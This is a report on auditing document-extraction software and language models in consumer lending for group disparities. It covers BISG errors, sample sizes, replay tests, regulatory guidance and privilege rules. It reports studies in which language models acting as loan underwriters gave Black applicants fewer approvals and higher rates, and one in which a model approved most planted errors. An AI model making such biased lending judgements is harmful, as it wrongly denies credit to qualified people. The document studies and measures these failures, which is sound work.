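The software wrongly failed 72 qualified applicants in group B and 12 in group A. The lender could still present a correct but narrow finding, that it treated people with the same extracted deposits alike, as proof that it treats the groups equally.

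Coots and colleagues make a similar criticism of regression audits of credit models. If a model doesn't use race, an auditor who controls for all its inputs will correctly find that race has no direct effect, even if the model misjudges one group's risk. They also note that regulators rarely have all the inputs, and that leaving some out can give misleading results. The obvious remedy is to get more of the lender's data, but for the invented lender this makes the 6-point gap disappear from the audit.

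Bad data misleads the auditor differently if staff decide from the paper statements and she uses software to extract the deposits for her audit. Suppose each extra $1,000 in true deposits raises anyone's chance of approval by *β*, whatever their group. Let *μ*A and *μ*B be the groups' true average deposits, and *λ* the share of the variation in extracted deposits within each group that comes from random reading errors. If the software also understates group B's deposits by *δ* more than group A's, the auditor will estimate a group effect of

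*λβ*(*μ*B − *μ*A) + (1 − *λ*)*βδ*,

although the true effect is zero. With *β* at 5 points, *λ* at 0.2, and group B's true average $2,000 lower, random errors alone make group B seem to be at a 2-point disadvantage. She might accuse the staff of discrimination that didn't happen. If the software also understates group B's deposits by $400 more, the second term adds 1.6 points in group B's favour and nearly hides the false alarm. The same kind of error could hide real discrimination by the staff.

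### File reviews and paired testers

In a comparative file review, an examiner picks refused applicants from one group and approved applicants from another who look similarly qualified. She then reads their files to see whether the lender treated the applicants differently, for instance by helping only one applicant explain a late payment.

This method is the most likely to reveal a misread statement, because the statement should be in the file. If the examiner drew 50 of group B's 468 refusals at random and added up the deposits herself, she would expect to find about eight mistakes, but she would find none if she compared only the extracted totals.

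Fair-lending examiners may be least likely to review the files with the largest extraction errors. They usually select refused applicants who nearly qualified, rather than a random sample, because these make the most telling comparisons. If the software missed most of a bakery's deposits and recorded $4,000 a month, the bakery would look like an obvious refusal, and the examiner probably wouldn't review its file.

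Matched-pair testing does not use the lender's records. Two testers of different races, with similar finances on paper, approach the same lender and compare how it treats them. According to Gaebler and colleagues, social scientists and government agencies have used experiments of this general kind for at least fifty years. But lying on a loan application can be a crime, so testers usually stop at the enquiry stage. Extraction begins only when an applicant uploads documents, so these tests usually don't reach it.

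### The search for a less discriminatory model

When an audit shows a disparity, the lender can look for a different model that predicts repayment about as well with less disparity. Analysts train many versions with different variables or settings and compare them. Every version uses the same extracted fields, so the search may work around reading errors but can't correct them.

The hypothetical lender has no model to retrain, but it could try a lower minimum. If the software never understated anyone's average by more than $400, a minimum of $9,600 would let in all 84 applicants who had wrongly failed. It would also let in people from both groups whose true averages were between $9,600 and $10,000. Reading the statements correctly would help group B without letting in these weaker borrowers, but a lender that tried only the lower minimum might conclude that it has to accept them to treat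 group B better.

### Repayment as a check

Coots and colleagues propose a test that compares how profitable loans to different groups are, without using the lender's input data. If the lender prices loans accurately, profits should be about equal across groups. Higher profits from one group suggest that the lender is charging its members too much for the risk they pose.

Coots and colleagues compared returns on 79,251 three-year personal loans that an online platform made in 2019. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. By this measure, the platform gave Black borrowers and men relatively favourable terms. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but that can't explain the result, because its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest.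 The researchers attribute the differences to errors in predicting risk. The platform wouldn't share its model, so they built a stand-in, which underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women.

This kind of test could reveal some misread documents. If software understates a group's incomes and the lender charges them more as a result, loans to those borrowers should be unusually profitable. But the test requires repayment data, so it would miss the invented lender's 84 wrongly refused applicants, who never got loans.

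### How a misread surname distorts BISG

All of these methods except paired testing require the auditor to know each applicant's group. Mortgage lenders collect this information, but US law generally bars other lenders from asking about race. Auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses with BISG, as Coots and colleagues did. For each race, the method multiplies two numbers:

P(race | surname) × P(neighbourhood | race).

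For each race, the method multiplies the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to that race by the share of people of that race who live in the applicant's neighbourhood. It then divides each product by the total for all races to get the estimated probabilities. The method assumes that, within a race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

Suppose an applicant's surname is Le, which is common among Vietnamese Americans, and the software reads it as Lee. The figures below are invented and cover only three groups:

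| | Asian | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| People named Le | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| People named Lee | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| People in her neighbourhood, per 100,000 of that race nationally | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Estimate for Le** | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| **Estimate for Lee** | 18% | 67% | 15% |

An extraction error that adds one letter to an applicant's surname, turning it into Lee, can change her most likely race in the audit from Asian to White. If the lender then refuses her because Lee doesn't match her identity card, the audit counts her mostly as a refused White applicant. The error harms her and removes most of the evidence of that harm from the figures for Asian applicants.

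In the invented example, suppose the software misreads the surnames of 100 people in group B and the audit counts them all in group A. If the lender approved only 40 of them, group A's approval rate would appear to be 57.5% (632 of 1,100) and group B's 54.7% (492 of 900). The adverse impact ratio would rise from 0.90 to 0.95. If the lender had approved these 100 people at the same rate as the rest of group B, the ratio would rise only to 0.91. The audit is therefore most misleading when the people whose names the software misreads are also those it most often causes the lender to refuse.

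BISG also makes mistakes when names are read correctly. Many Black and White Americans share surnames such as Williams, so their estimates depend heavily on address, and a woman who takes her husband's surname may get an estimate that fits him better. Auditors can use BISG's probabilities as weights or assign each person to the most likely group. Coots and colleagues got similar results with both methods, but neither corrects a misread surname. A lender that has the name the applicant typed can avoid misread surnames by running BISG on that name instead.

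### Auditing without anyone's race

Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, used the racial make-up of ZIP codes rather than surnames. They used regression to test whether it helped predict the VantageScore credit scores of about 500,000 people in North Carolina. They measured racial make-up with both census data and mortgage applications, because an area's credit applicants may differ from its residents.

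A misread surname can't affect this method, though a misread ZIP code could. The larger weakness is that a ZIP code describes an applicant's neighbours rather than the applicant. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil* (1980), a woman challenged the company's use of ZIP codes to score credit applications. Her evidence included a chart comparing acceptance rates with the share of non-White residents across Atlanta ZIP codes that Amoco rated poorly. The court found that she had not established even an initial case. Sandy and colleagues also examine the credit score, so their method would not reveal whether an applicant's pay stub was misread.

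### Testing a language model as the loan officer

Some researchers have adapted paired testing to language models that make the lending judgement themselves. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made three versions of each, with different credit scores. They labelled the applicant in each version once as Black and once as White, for a total of 6,000 applications, and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each one and at what interest rate.

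The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Among applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 points. Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap to 0.14 points.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, are less confident in such instructions, which they suspect can mask a bias without removing it. They tested five openly available models and found that adjusting the models' internal numbers reduced the racial gaps by a third on average. Their results also show why an auditor should check more than one outcome. In a simple test of one Mistral model, Black applicants with low credit scores got higher interest rates than White ones but also more confident approvals.

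Both of these experiments stated the applicant's race outright, although they are often grouped with name-swap audits. Gaebler and colleagues did swap names, along with pronouns and other signs of race and gender, to make eight versions of each teaching application. They gave these to eight models, which generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. Lenders therefore can't assume that a model will be biased in the direction they expect. All the models in these studies are now old, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current models.

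The three studies tested the models' decisions, but none measured how accurately the models read documents. A lender that decides by a fixed rule has no model decisions to test. If an auditor swapped the names in the invented lender's extracted data, both applications in each pair would get the same decision, because the rule ignores names.

Swapping names on the bank statements themselves would also test the extraction layer, but it would reveal only the errors that names cause. If the software skips a deposit because of a credit union's page layout, it will skip that deposit in both versions of the statement. Gaebler and colleagues call this kind of experiment a conservative measure of disparate impact.

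### Whether banks must validate an extractor

Banks' own procedures for testing models could catch reading errors before a fair-lending audit begins. In April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple rule-based processes, and a footnote excludes generative AI from the guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly.

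The guidance covers neither half of the hypothetical lender's process, because a $10,000 minimum is a simple rule and a language model that reads bank statements is most naturally classed as generative AI. It also doesn't mention document extraction. Traditional OCR isn't generative, but a bank could argue that it falls outside the guidance too, because copying a printed number doesn't produce an estimate.

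The 2011 guidance was broader, though it might not have settled the matter either. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the 2011 definition also required a quantitative estimate, but it didn't require a complex method and didn't expressly exclude rule-based software. The 2011 guidance also called for a review of each model at least once a year, which the new version drops.

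An extractor can still come under scrutiny indirectly. If a bank feeds extracted income into a statistical credit model, the guidance covers that model and lists data quality among the things testing may assess. A thorough validator could then compare the income field with the pay stubs. But the guidance is not binding, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

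The guidance leaves banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside its scope under their general risk management. Sullivan & Cromwell stress that generative AI is therefore not exempt from oversight. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gave its examiners a framework for assessing AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The OCC (2026) says the framework applies more to generative AI and suggests classifying a technology's risk by the consequences of failure rather than by its sophistication. On that basis, an extractor whose output can trigger an automatic refusal deserves more attention than a chatbot that drafts internal emails.

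Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework describes some model-risk principles as potentially "instructive" for these systems. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare failures that could cause serious harm, which would suit an extractor that is usually right. But it creates no new requirements for banks.

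More guidance may follow. In April, the federal regulators said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative AI. The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned when it reported on it in June, and the regulators do not appear to have issued it since. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have questions and risk tiers for AI examinations from their umbrella group. The federal guidance and the OCC's framework are for banks, so neither applies directly to nonbank lenders such as Rocket Mortgage.

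## How to audit the extraction step

Current fair-lending methods rarely compare extracted values with the source document. An audit that makes this comparison has six steps. Researchers have tried most of them in some form, usually on documents other than loan files, but nobody appears to have published results from the whole sequence.

| Step | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep the document, extracted fields, confidence scores and model version | US lenders must already keep the documents; the rest is largely a proposal |
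| 2. Have people transcribe a random sample without seeing the software's output | Tried in research; no lender seems to have published one |
| 3. Compare field error rates by group, separating errors that help from errors that hurt | The vendor Bizzi describes a comparison by customer type but publishes no results |
| 4. Run the decision rule on both true and extracted values | Proposal |
| 5. Test pairs of documents that differ in one feature | Tried separately for names, file formats and photographs |
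| 6. Repeat after each model update | Ordinary practice in software testing; a proposal for fair lending |

### Records to keep

The lender should keep each file exactly as the applicant uploaded it, because a compressed or converted copy may be easier or harder to read. It should also record the instructions it gave the model. If a reviewer changes a field, the lender should keep both the old value and the new one.

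Gurram attaches to each extracted value a confidence score, its place on the page, and a record of whether the software accepted it or sent it to a person. Knowing the place on the page makes checking faster, and whether the software can find the value there also helps indicate how likely it is to be right. On the receipts in Gurram's test, values that the software could locate in the document were right 35 percentage points more often than values it couldn't.

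Failed extractions belong in the log too. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) used a language model to extract demographic details from text that other models had written, and counted 46 records as failures because the extractor couldn't resolve them. If a lender dropped such files, its audit would omit the documents that are hardest for its software to process.

US record-keeping rules cover some of the records an audit needs. Even when an application doesn't need a decision notice, CFPB rules require lenders to keep all recorded information they have about the applicant, which arguably includes extracted fields and confidence scores. Lenders would have to choose to keep the model's version number, because it isn't information about the applicant.

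### Blind transcription

The sample should come from all applications, including refused ones and those that applicants abandoned while waiting for manual review. Two people type the fields from each original document without seeing the software's values, the lender's decision or each other's work. A third person settles any disagreements.

It would be quicker to show people the extracted values and ask them to correct mistakes. Cafferata and colleagues did something similar when they improved an existing set of place-name labels. Where the old labels differed from GPT-4o's output, their annotator chose the better version. The researchers acknowledge that this is less thorough than labelling from scratch. If the old labels and GPT-4o's output contained the same mistake, the annotator would not have reviewed it.

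People make mistakes too, and how many depends on the task. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008:

| Method | Share of fields with an error |
|---|---|
| Finding information in medical records | 6.57% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% |
| One person typing | 0.29% |
| Two people typing independently | 0.14% |

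These averages are rough, because different ways of counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more. Copying a wage from a W-2 is probably most like typing. Deciding which deposits on a hairdresser's bank statement are business income is more like searching a medical record, so the transcribers need written rules. Otherwise they may disagree about what counts as income even when the software has read every number correctly.

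### How many documents

Suppose the software gets the income field wrong on 5% of group B's documents and 2% of group A's. The number of documents an auditor needs from each group to detect this is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are really equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists. The answer is about 585. Smaller differences require far more documents:

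| Error rates | Documents per group |
|---|---|
| 12% and 2% | 99 |
| 5% and 2% | 585 |
| 3% and 2% | 3,820 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 |

A small check can seem reassuring but find too few errors to show whether error rates differ by group. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports a manual check of a language model's extractions from 100 randomly chosen texts, which found six errors and no pattern by social group. If the texts had been split evenly between two groups, chance alone would divide six errors at least as unevenly as five to one about 20% of the time. The researchers sensibly also checked for extraction errors behind every statistically significant disparity they reported.

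Careless transcription increases the number of documents an audit needs. If the people typing the true values were wrong 6.57% of the time in both groups, the software would appear to be wrong on about 11.2% of documents in one group and 8.4% in the other, instead of 5% and 2%. The auditor would then need about 1,770 documents per group.

An auditor who checks several fields per document needs fewer documents, but more fields in total because one blurred page can spoil many of them. With *m* fields per document and a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the total is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if the errors were independent. For ten fields and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1.9 times 585, or about 1,110 fields from 111 documents per group. This sample tests only the average error rate across the ten fields, and testing the income field alone still takes 585 documents.

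### Rare groups and decisive errors

If group B makes up 4% of applicants, a simple random sample would need about 14,600 documents to include 585 from that group. Sampling each group separately requires far fewer documents.

Errors that change decisions are also rare, so the auditor can look for them where they are most common. In the invented example, a sample of 100 applications from group B would contain about seven false denials, while a sample of 100 refusals from that group would contain about 15. Applicants whose extracted deposits are just below the minimum deserve extra attention, since a small error could have decided their case. But the sample still needs some applicants who appear to be far below the minimum, in case the software missed most of their deposits.

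The auditor then has to weight the results. Suppose she checks half of group B's 468 refusals and a tenth of its 532 approvals. Each refusal in her sample represents two refusals, and each approval represents ten approvals. On average, she would find 36 qualified applicants among the refusals and about 53 among the approvals. Without weights, the false denial rate would seem to be about 40% (36 of 89). With weights, she gets the correct rate of 12%, or 72 ÷ (72 + 528).

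The weights make each mistake among the approvals count as ten. This makes estimates based on a few approvals less precise, so the auditor should calculate margins of error from the weighted sample.

### Errors that help and errors that hurt

For each amount, the auditor subtracts the true value from the extracted one. A positive result helps the applicant if the field is income and hurts her if it is debt. Suppose the software misreads income on 5% of documents in both groups. In group A, the extracted income is too high on 3% of documents and too low on 2%. In group B, it is too high on 1% and too low on 4%. Harmful errors are twice as common in group B, even though the overall error rates are the same.

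The auditor should require an exact match for amounts, because partial-credit scoring would rate $4,130 as nearly correct when the true amount is $4,310. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) tested extraction from noisy forms and receipts and found that OCR errors often left a field recognisable but corrupted its date, address or amount.

Each field also needs its own error rate, because an average can hide poor results on a single field. In *Beyond Accuracy*, GPT-5 had the highest overall score among the commercial models on 750 synthetic checks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very badly on the date. Date errors might not matter to a lender that only needs the amount, but they would matter to one that uses dates to tell whether a pay stub is recent.

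### Replaying the decisions

To find out who was refused a loan because of extraction errors, the auditor runs the decision rule twice for each application in the sample, first on the extracted values and then on the transcribed ones. Field errors alone don't show this. For each group, she counts how many refusals become approvals and how many approvals become refusals. If she checked every file in the invented example, 12 refusals in group A and 72 in group B would become approvals, and four approvals in each group would become refusals.

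Correcting errors in data can make little difference to an average. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* examined four clinical trials of a drug for intestinal worms. Entering the data twice removed errors in every trial but had little effect on the estimates of how well the drug worked. Most of a lender's extraction errors may be similarly harmless, but a single error can still matter to a loan applicant, because the decision depends on her own file rather than on many people's data together.

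Replay also measures how much extraction adds to an approval gap. When only 500 people in group B truly qualified, the invented lender's gap was 14.7 percentage points. With true values it would have been 10, so extraction added 4.7 points. The earlier method of splitting the gap attributed 5.5 points to errors. The figures differ because replay removes both groups' errors, while the earlier method measured the effect of the difference between their error rates.

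If the rule uses several fields, the auditor can replace them with true values one at a time to see which caused the refusal. She can also run the rule on applications that people abandoned to learn how many would have been approved.

Replay works best when the lender uses a fixed decision rule. If the lender uses a statistical model, the auditor can run it on the true values, but its developers may have trained it on misread data. In that case, replay wouldn't show what decisions a model trained on accurate data would have produced.

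### Designing paired-document tests

A paired-document test helps identify the cause of an error. The auditor creates documents for invented people, so she knows the true values and doesn't have to transcribe anything or estimate anyone's race.

| Feature | First version | Second version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Common surname | Rare surname of similar length | Amounts, employer, layout |
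| Language | English payslip | Checked translation into Spanish | Amounts, currency, layout |
| Layout | Large bank's statement | Small credit union's statement | Transactions and balances |
| Image quality | Downloaded PDF | Phone photograph in poor light | The document itself |
| Business type | Two large payments from clients | Thirty small payouts from delivery apps | Total income, bank, dates |

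The auditor should produce both versions in the same way. If she leaves one pay stub untouched and pastes a new name onto the other, a difference in the results may come from the editing rather than the name. She should also use the lender's normal instructions and settings, and run each document several times, because some models return different results for the same file.

A test of names should include many names. *When Low CER is Not Enough* reports that one model corrected the misspelt Spanish word "avejas" but did not correct "permamentes", so testing only one or two altered names could easily be misleading. Gaebler and colleagues used 20 first-and-last-name pairs for each combination of race and gender. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which argues that an audit's design can affect results about as much as demographic bias does, used five per combination and acknowledges that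 this limits its conclusions about individual names.

Names also carry several signals at once. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists cultural background, apparent social class and how often the name occurs in training data. Frequency in training data may matter most for extraction. An auditor who included common and rare names from every group could more easily tell whether the software has trouble with Vietnamese names in general or only with rare names.

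Gaebler and colleagues also checked that their changes worked by asking the models to identify each invented applicant's race and gender. An auditor can do a similar check on extraction by having people read both versions of each document. If nobody can read the amount in a dark photograph, a blank field is the correct output.

An auditor checking image quality can start with problems that cause errors in practice. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classified 497 errors on scanned forms used to assess children for attention disorders. Poor scans, including rotated and blurred pages, caused 23.9% of the errors, and answers that people had corrected or written over caused 8.2%. Upside-down scans systematically lowered accuracy. A lender could easily fix this by turning pages upright before the model reads them.

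To analyse the results, the auditor looks at the pairs in which the software read only one version correctly. Suppose that, out of 300 pairs, the software read only the common-name version correctly in 18 and only the rare-name version correctly in 6. If names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This calculation assumes the pairs are independent, which they may not be if all 300 came from 15 original pay stubs. In that case, the auditor should group the results by pay stub, much as Gaebler and colleagues grouped theirs by original job application.

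These tests measure the effect of a feature but not how many applicants have it. A lender might find that photographs double the error rate, yet receive almost none. The auditor needs the random sample to find out how much each problem matters.

### Testing each update

The lender can test every new model on the documents it has already transcribed. This comparison can detect small differences between the old and new models because both read the same pages. The lender should keep these documents private so that the vendor can't tune its software to them, and add recent ones as banks and payroll companies change their layouts.

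If accuracy changes after a vendor replaces several components at once, the lender could look for the cause by changing one component at a time, provided the vendor lets it run them separately. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026), which extracted doctors' details from directories published in 1912 and 1921, compared two workflows that used the same code, language model and instructions but different OCR.

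Some vendors may change a model without announcing it. Running the same few dozen documents through the extraction step every week would reveal a large change in the error rate, though not a rise from 2% to 3%.

### Race data and privacy

Mortgage lenders can do steps 3 and 4 with the race, ethnicity and sex that applicants reported. Most other lenders can't ask for this information, but CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* makes an exception for a self-test, a voluntary check of the lender's own compliance. The lender must tell people that answering is optional, why it is asking, and that it may not use the answer against them. If it will go by appearance or surname when someone doesn't answer, it must tell them that too.

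This exception may not cover the whole audit, because the CFPB doesn't count an analysis of existing loan files as a self-test. For small-business loans, covered lenders will have to collect owners' demographic details, but CFPB rules require them to keep those details separate from the applications. An auditor would have to link the details to the applications without showing them to the people who decide on loans.

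The remaining option is to estimate race with a method such as BISG. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using such estimates to check their compliance. The CFPB didn't forbid the practice, but it declined to confirm that it was allowed because it considered an answer too detailed for a regulation.

Estimates also depend on which names the software finds. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared how a language model and research assistants identified speakers in public meetings. The model supplied 128 names where the assistants had found none. Of the 92 that had more than one word, 22 matched a voter record, so even an invented name can be given a demographic estimate. Missed names also introduce bias if the model misses them more often in some groups than in others, although the paper argues that they don't because those speakers go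 unmatched.

A mortgage lender can check its estimates of applicants' race against the race they reported. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) made this comparison for 19,998 voters and recorded how many names in each racial group a tool left unclassified. Lenders should report that figure too, since dropping unclassified applicants could hide the people whose names are hardest for the tool to classify.

Some useful comparisons don't require data on applicants' race. Lenders can generally ask for an applicant's age, so they can compare error rates by age, as well as by bank, file type, document language or surname length. If the software misreads one credit union's statements ten times as often as others, the lender has reason to fix the problem without first proving the demographics of the credit union's members.

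The audit creates privacy risks, because a bank statement can reveal medical bills, donations and a person's daily movements. Transcribers probably need to see the whole page, on a secure system that doesn't let them copy it. Showing them only part of the page would reduce the privacy risk, but if the software chose the crop, it might show them the wrong line. The lender can keep group labels in a separate file and delete the transcriptions when it no longer needs them.

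### Instructions and second readers

If the audit finds a problem, the easiest fix is to tell the model to copy the text exactly, but this doesn't always work. GPT-4o had this instruction in the lease experiment and still changed "Jame" to "Jane". A lender should therefore test the instruction on its own documents before adopting it.

A second extraction system can help catch more errors if both systems process the page independently and a person checks any field where they disagree. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) reports error rates of 8.7% and 4.4% for two models on historical documents. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 0.4% of fields (0.087 × 0.044), and they would rarely give the same wrong answer.

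Poor print can mislead two OCR models at once. *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026) paired each of two OCR models with two ways of extracting fields. When a language model did the extracting, 71% of errors occurred with both OCR models. Fields on which all four combinations agreed were right 98.7% of the time, compared with a little over 87% for all fields.

Kumar got a similar benefit by sending two different requests to one model. With his combined confidence score, the system could accept 80% of invoice fields at 99.1% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for all fields. The test was small, but it suggests that a lender doesn't always need a second vendor.

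The second system should extract the data from the document itself rather than review the first system's answers. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, a model asked to review a table approved most of the errors that researchers had planted. For names, traditional OCR may be a good second system because it doesn't replace odd words with likely ones.

The time a second reading takes depends heavily on the type of system. Ng and colleagues tested several on Malaysian bank statements. A program that took the text directly from the PDF and passed it to a small language model averaged less than five seconds per statement, while vision-language models that read the page as an image took 104 to 150 seconds. The fast method doesn't work on photographs, so second readings may take longest for the applicants who most need them.

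A vendor can also retrain its model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, training on 3,000 synthetic checks made the best openly available models outperform every commercial model without that training. Checks are simple and the test documents were also synthetic, so retraining might help less with tax returns. If the software has trouble with some applicants' data files, converting them to a format it reads well may be enough.

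### Arithmetic checks

Ordinary code can check a bank statement's transactions against its balances, or a pay stub's deductions against its net pay. These checks cost almost nothing to run and catch most single misread amounts. They can't catch misread names or two errors that cancel out. They also protect people with formal records better, since a handwritten receipt may have no totals to compare.

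Language models are much less reliable at reconciling a whole application. *FinBalance* (2026) gave models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts and asked for a balance sheet. The best model got every figure right only 46% of the time. This task is harder than checking one statement, but a lender would be safer using code to do the sums and sending contradictions between documents to a person.

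### Letting applicants check the data

The lender could show applicants the important fields before it decides: "We read your monthly income as $4,130. Is this correct?" An applicant knows her own name and roughly what she earns, and the question adds perhaps a minute to the application. If she corrects a value, the lender can recheck the document. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this in lending, so its benefits are uncertain.

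People may click through without reading, or not know whether the lender means income before or after tax. They also have little reason to report an error in their favour, so this remedy would reduce false denials more than wrongful approvals.

The effect of applicant corrections on the gap between groups depends on who responds. In the invented example, if 60% of wrongly failed applicants corrected the error, false denials would fall from 12 to about 5 in group A and from 72 to about 29 in group B. If only 40% of those in group B corrected it, perhaps because the screen was in a language they read poorly, about 43 false denials would remain in that group. A clear question in the applicant's own language, with a picture of the line the software read, would probably help.

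### Direct payroll and bank feeds

A lender can avoid reading documents if the applicant lets it get data directly from her bank or her employer's payroll company. Nobody has to photograph a pay stub, so no model can misread $4,310 as $4,130. The software may still have to decide whether a deposit is income or a gift. There seems to be no published study of whether these direct data feeds reduce differences in extraction errors between groups.

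Bank and payroll feeds leave out people who are paid in cash or have no bank account. They may also leave out customers of small institutions that aren't connected, employees of firms that do payroll by hand, and people with foreign income. Self-employed people have no payroll record to share. Others may reasonably not want to give a lender access to their accounts.

As a result, feeds can reduce errors for both groups but still create a gap between them. Suppose the software misreads 5% of documents in each group, and the lender introduces error-free feeds. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B use them, the error rates fall to 1% and 3%. Applicants in group B are better off than before, but their error rate is now three times group A's. Lenders that adopt feeds should keep auditing the documents that applicants still upload, and shouldn't treat uploading a document as a sign of risk.

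### Cost and vendor secrecy

The audit's cost is modest for a lender with tens of thousands of applications. Typing the fields from 1,170 documents twice, at five minutes each time, takes 195 hours, or about $5,900 at an assumed $30 an hour. The third person's time and the analysis would add to that.

A small lender could more reasonably object that it may not receive 585 applications from a minority group even in several years. It could rely on paired-document tests, which don't depend on how many people apply, and ask its vendor for error rates pooled across many lenders.

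A lender can audit extraction software even if the vendor won't reveal how its model works, because the audit compares documents with the fields the software returns. The lender does need the right to run tests, a version number for each result and notice of updates. If the vendor refuses these terms, the lender can still compare the output with its own documents, but it may not learn why the output changed.

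### The legal risk of looking

An audit can produce evidence for a lawsuit. US law reduces this risk by making some self-tests privileged, so regulators and applicants generally can't obtain the results or use them to prove a violation. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* covers tests that create information the lender couldn't get from its loan files, and gives fictitious applicants and matched pairs as examples. Paired-document tests fit this description well, but blind transcription and replay probably don't because they analyse real applications.

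If a test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action. It also loses the privilege if it voluntarily publishes the results or uses them in its defence. The privilege doesn't apply to a lawsuit brought only under state law. Counsel Stack's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* sets out the Fair Housing Act's own version of the privilege.

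The 2026 rule also makes it less certain which tests are privileged. ECOA's privilege covers only tests designed to check compliance with ECOA, which the bureau no longer reads as covering disparate impact. A test of whether software treats Vietnamese surnames worse could still count as a check for disparate treatment, but that is harder to argue for a test of credit union layouts. Attorney-client privilege may still protect some of the work, since the regulation leaves it intact.

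A lender that finds a serious problem and ignores it may be in a worse legal position than one that never looked. But the evidence exists either way, because the bank statements are already in the lender's files and an applicant who sues could have someone add up the deposits. The law could also change again. Winthrop's *CFPB finalizes rule to eliminate disparate impact from Regulation B* warns banks that a future administration could take a different view of disparate impact and examine what they did in the meantime. A lender worried about the legal risk of finding a problem could start with paired-document tests, fix what they reveal, and then audit its real files.
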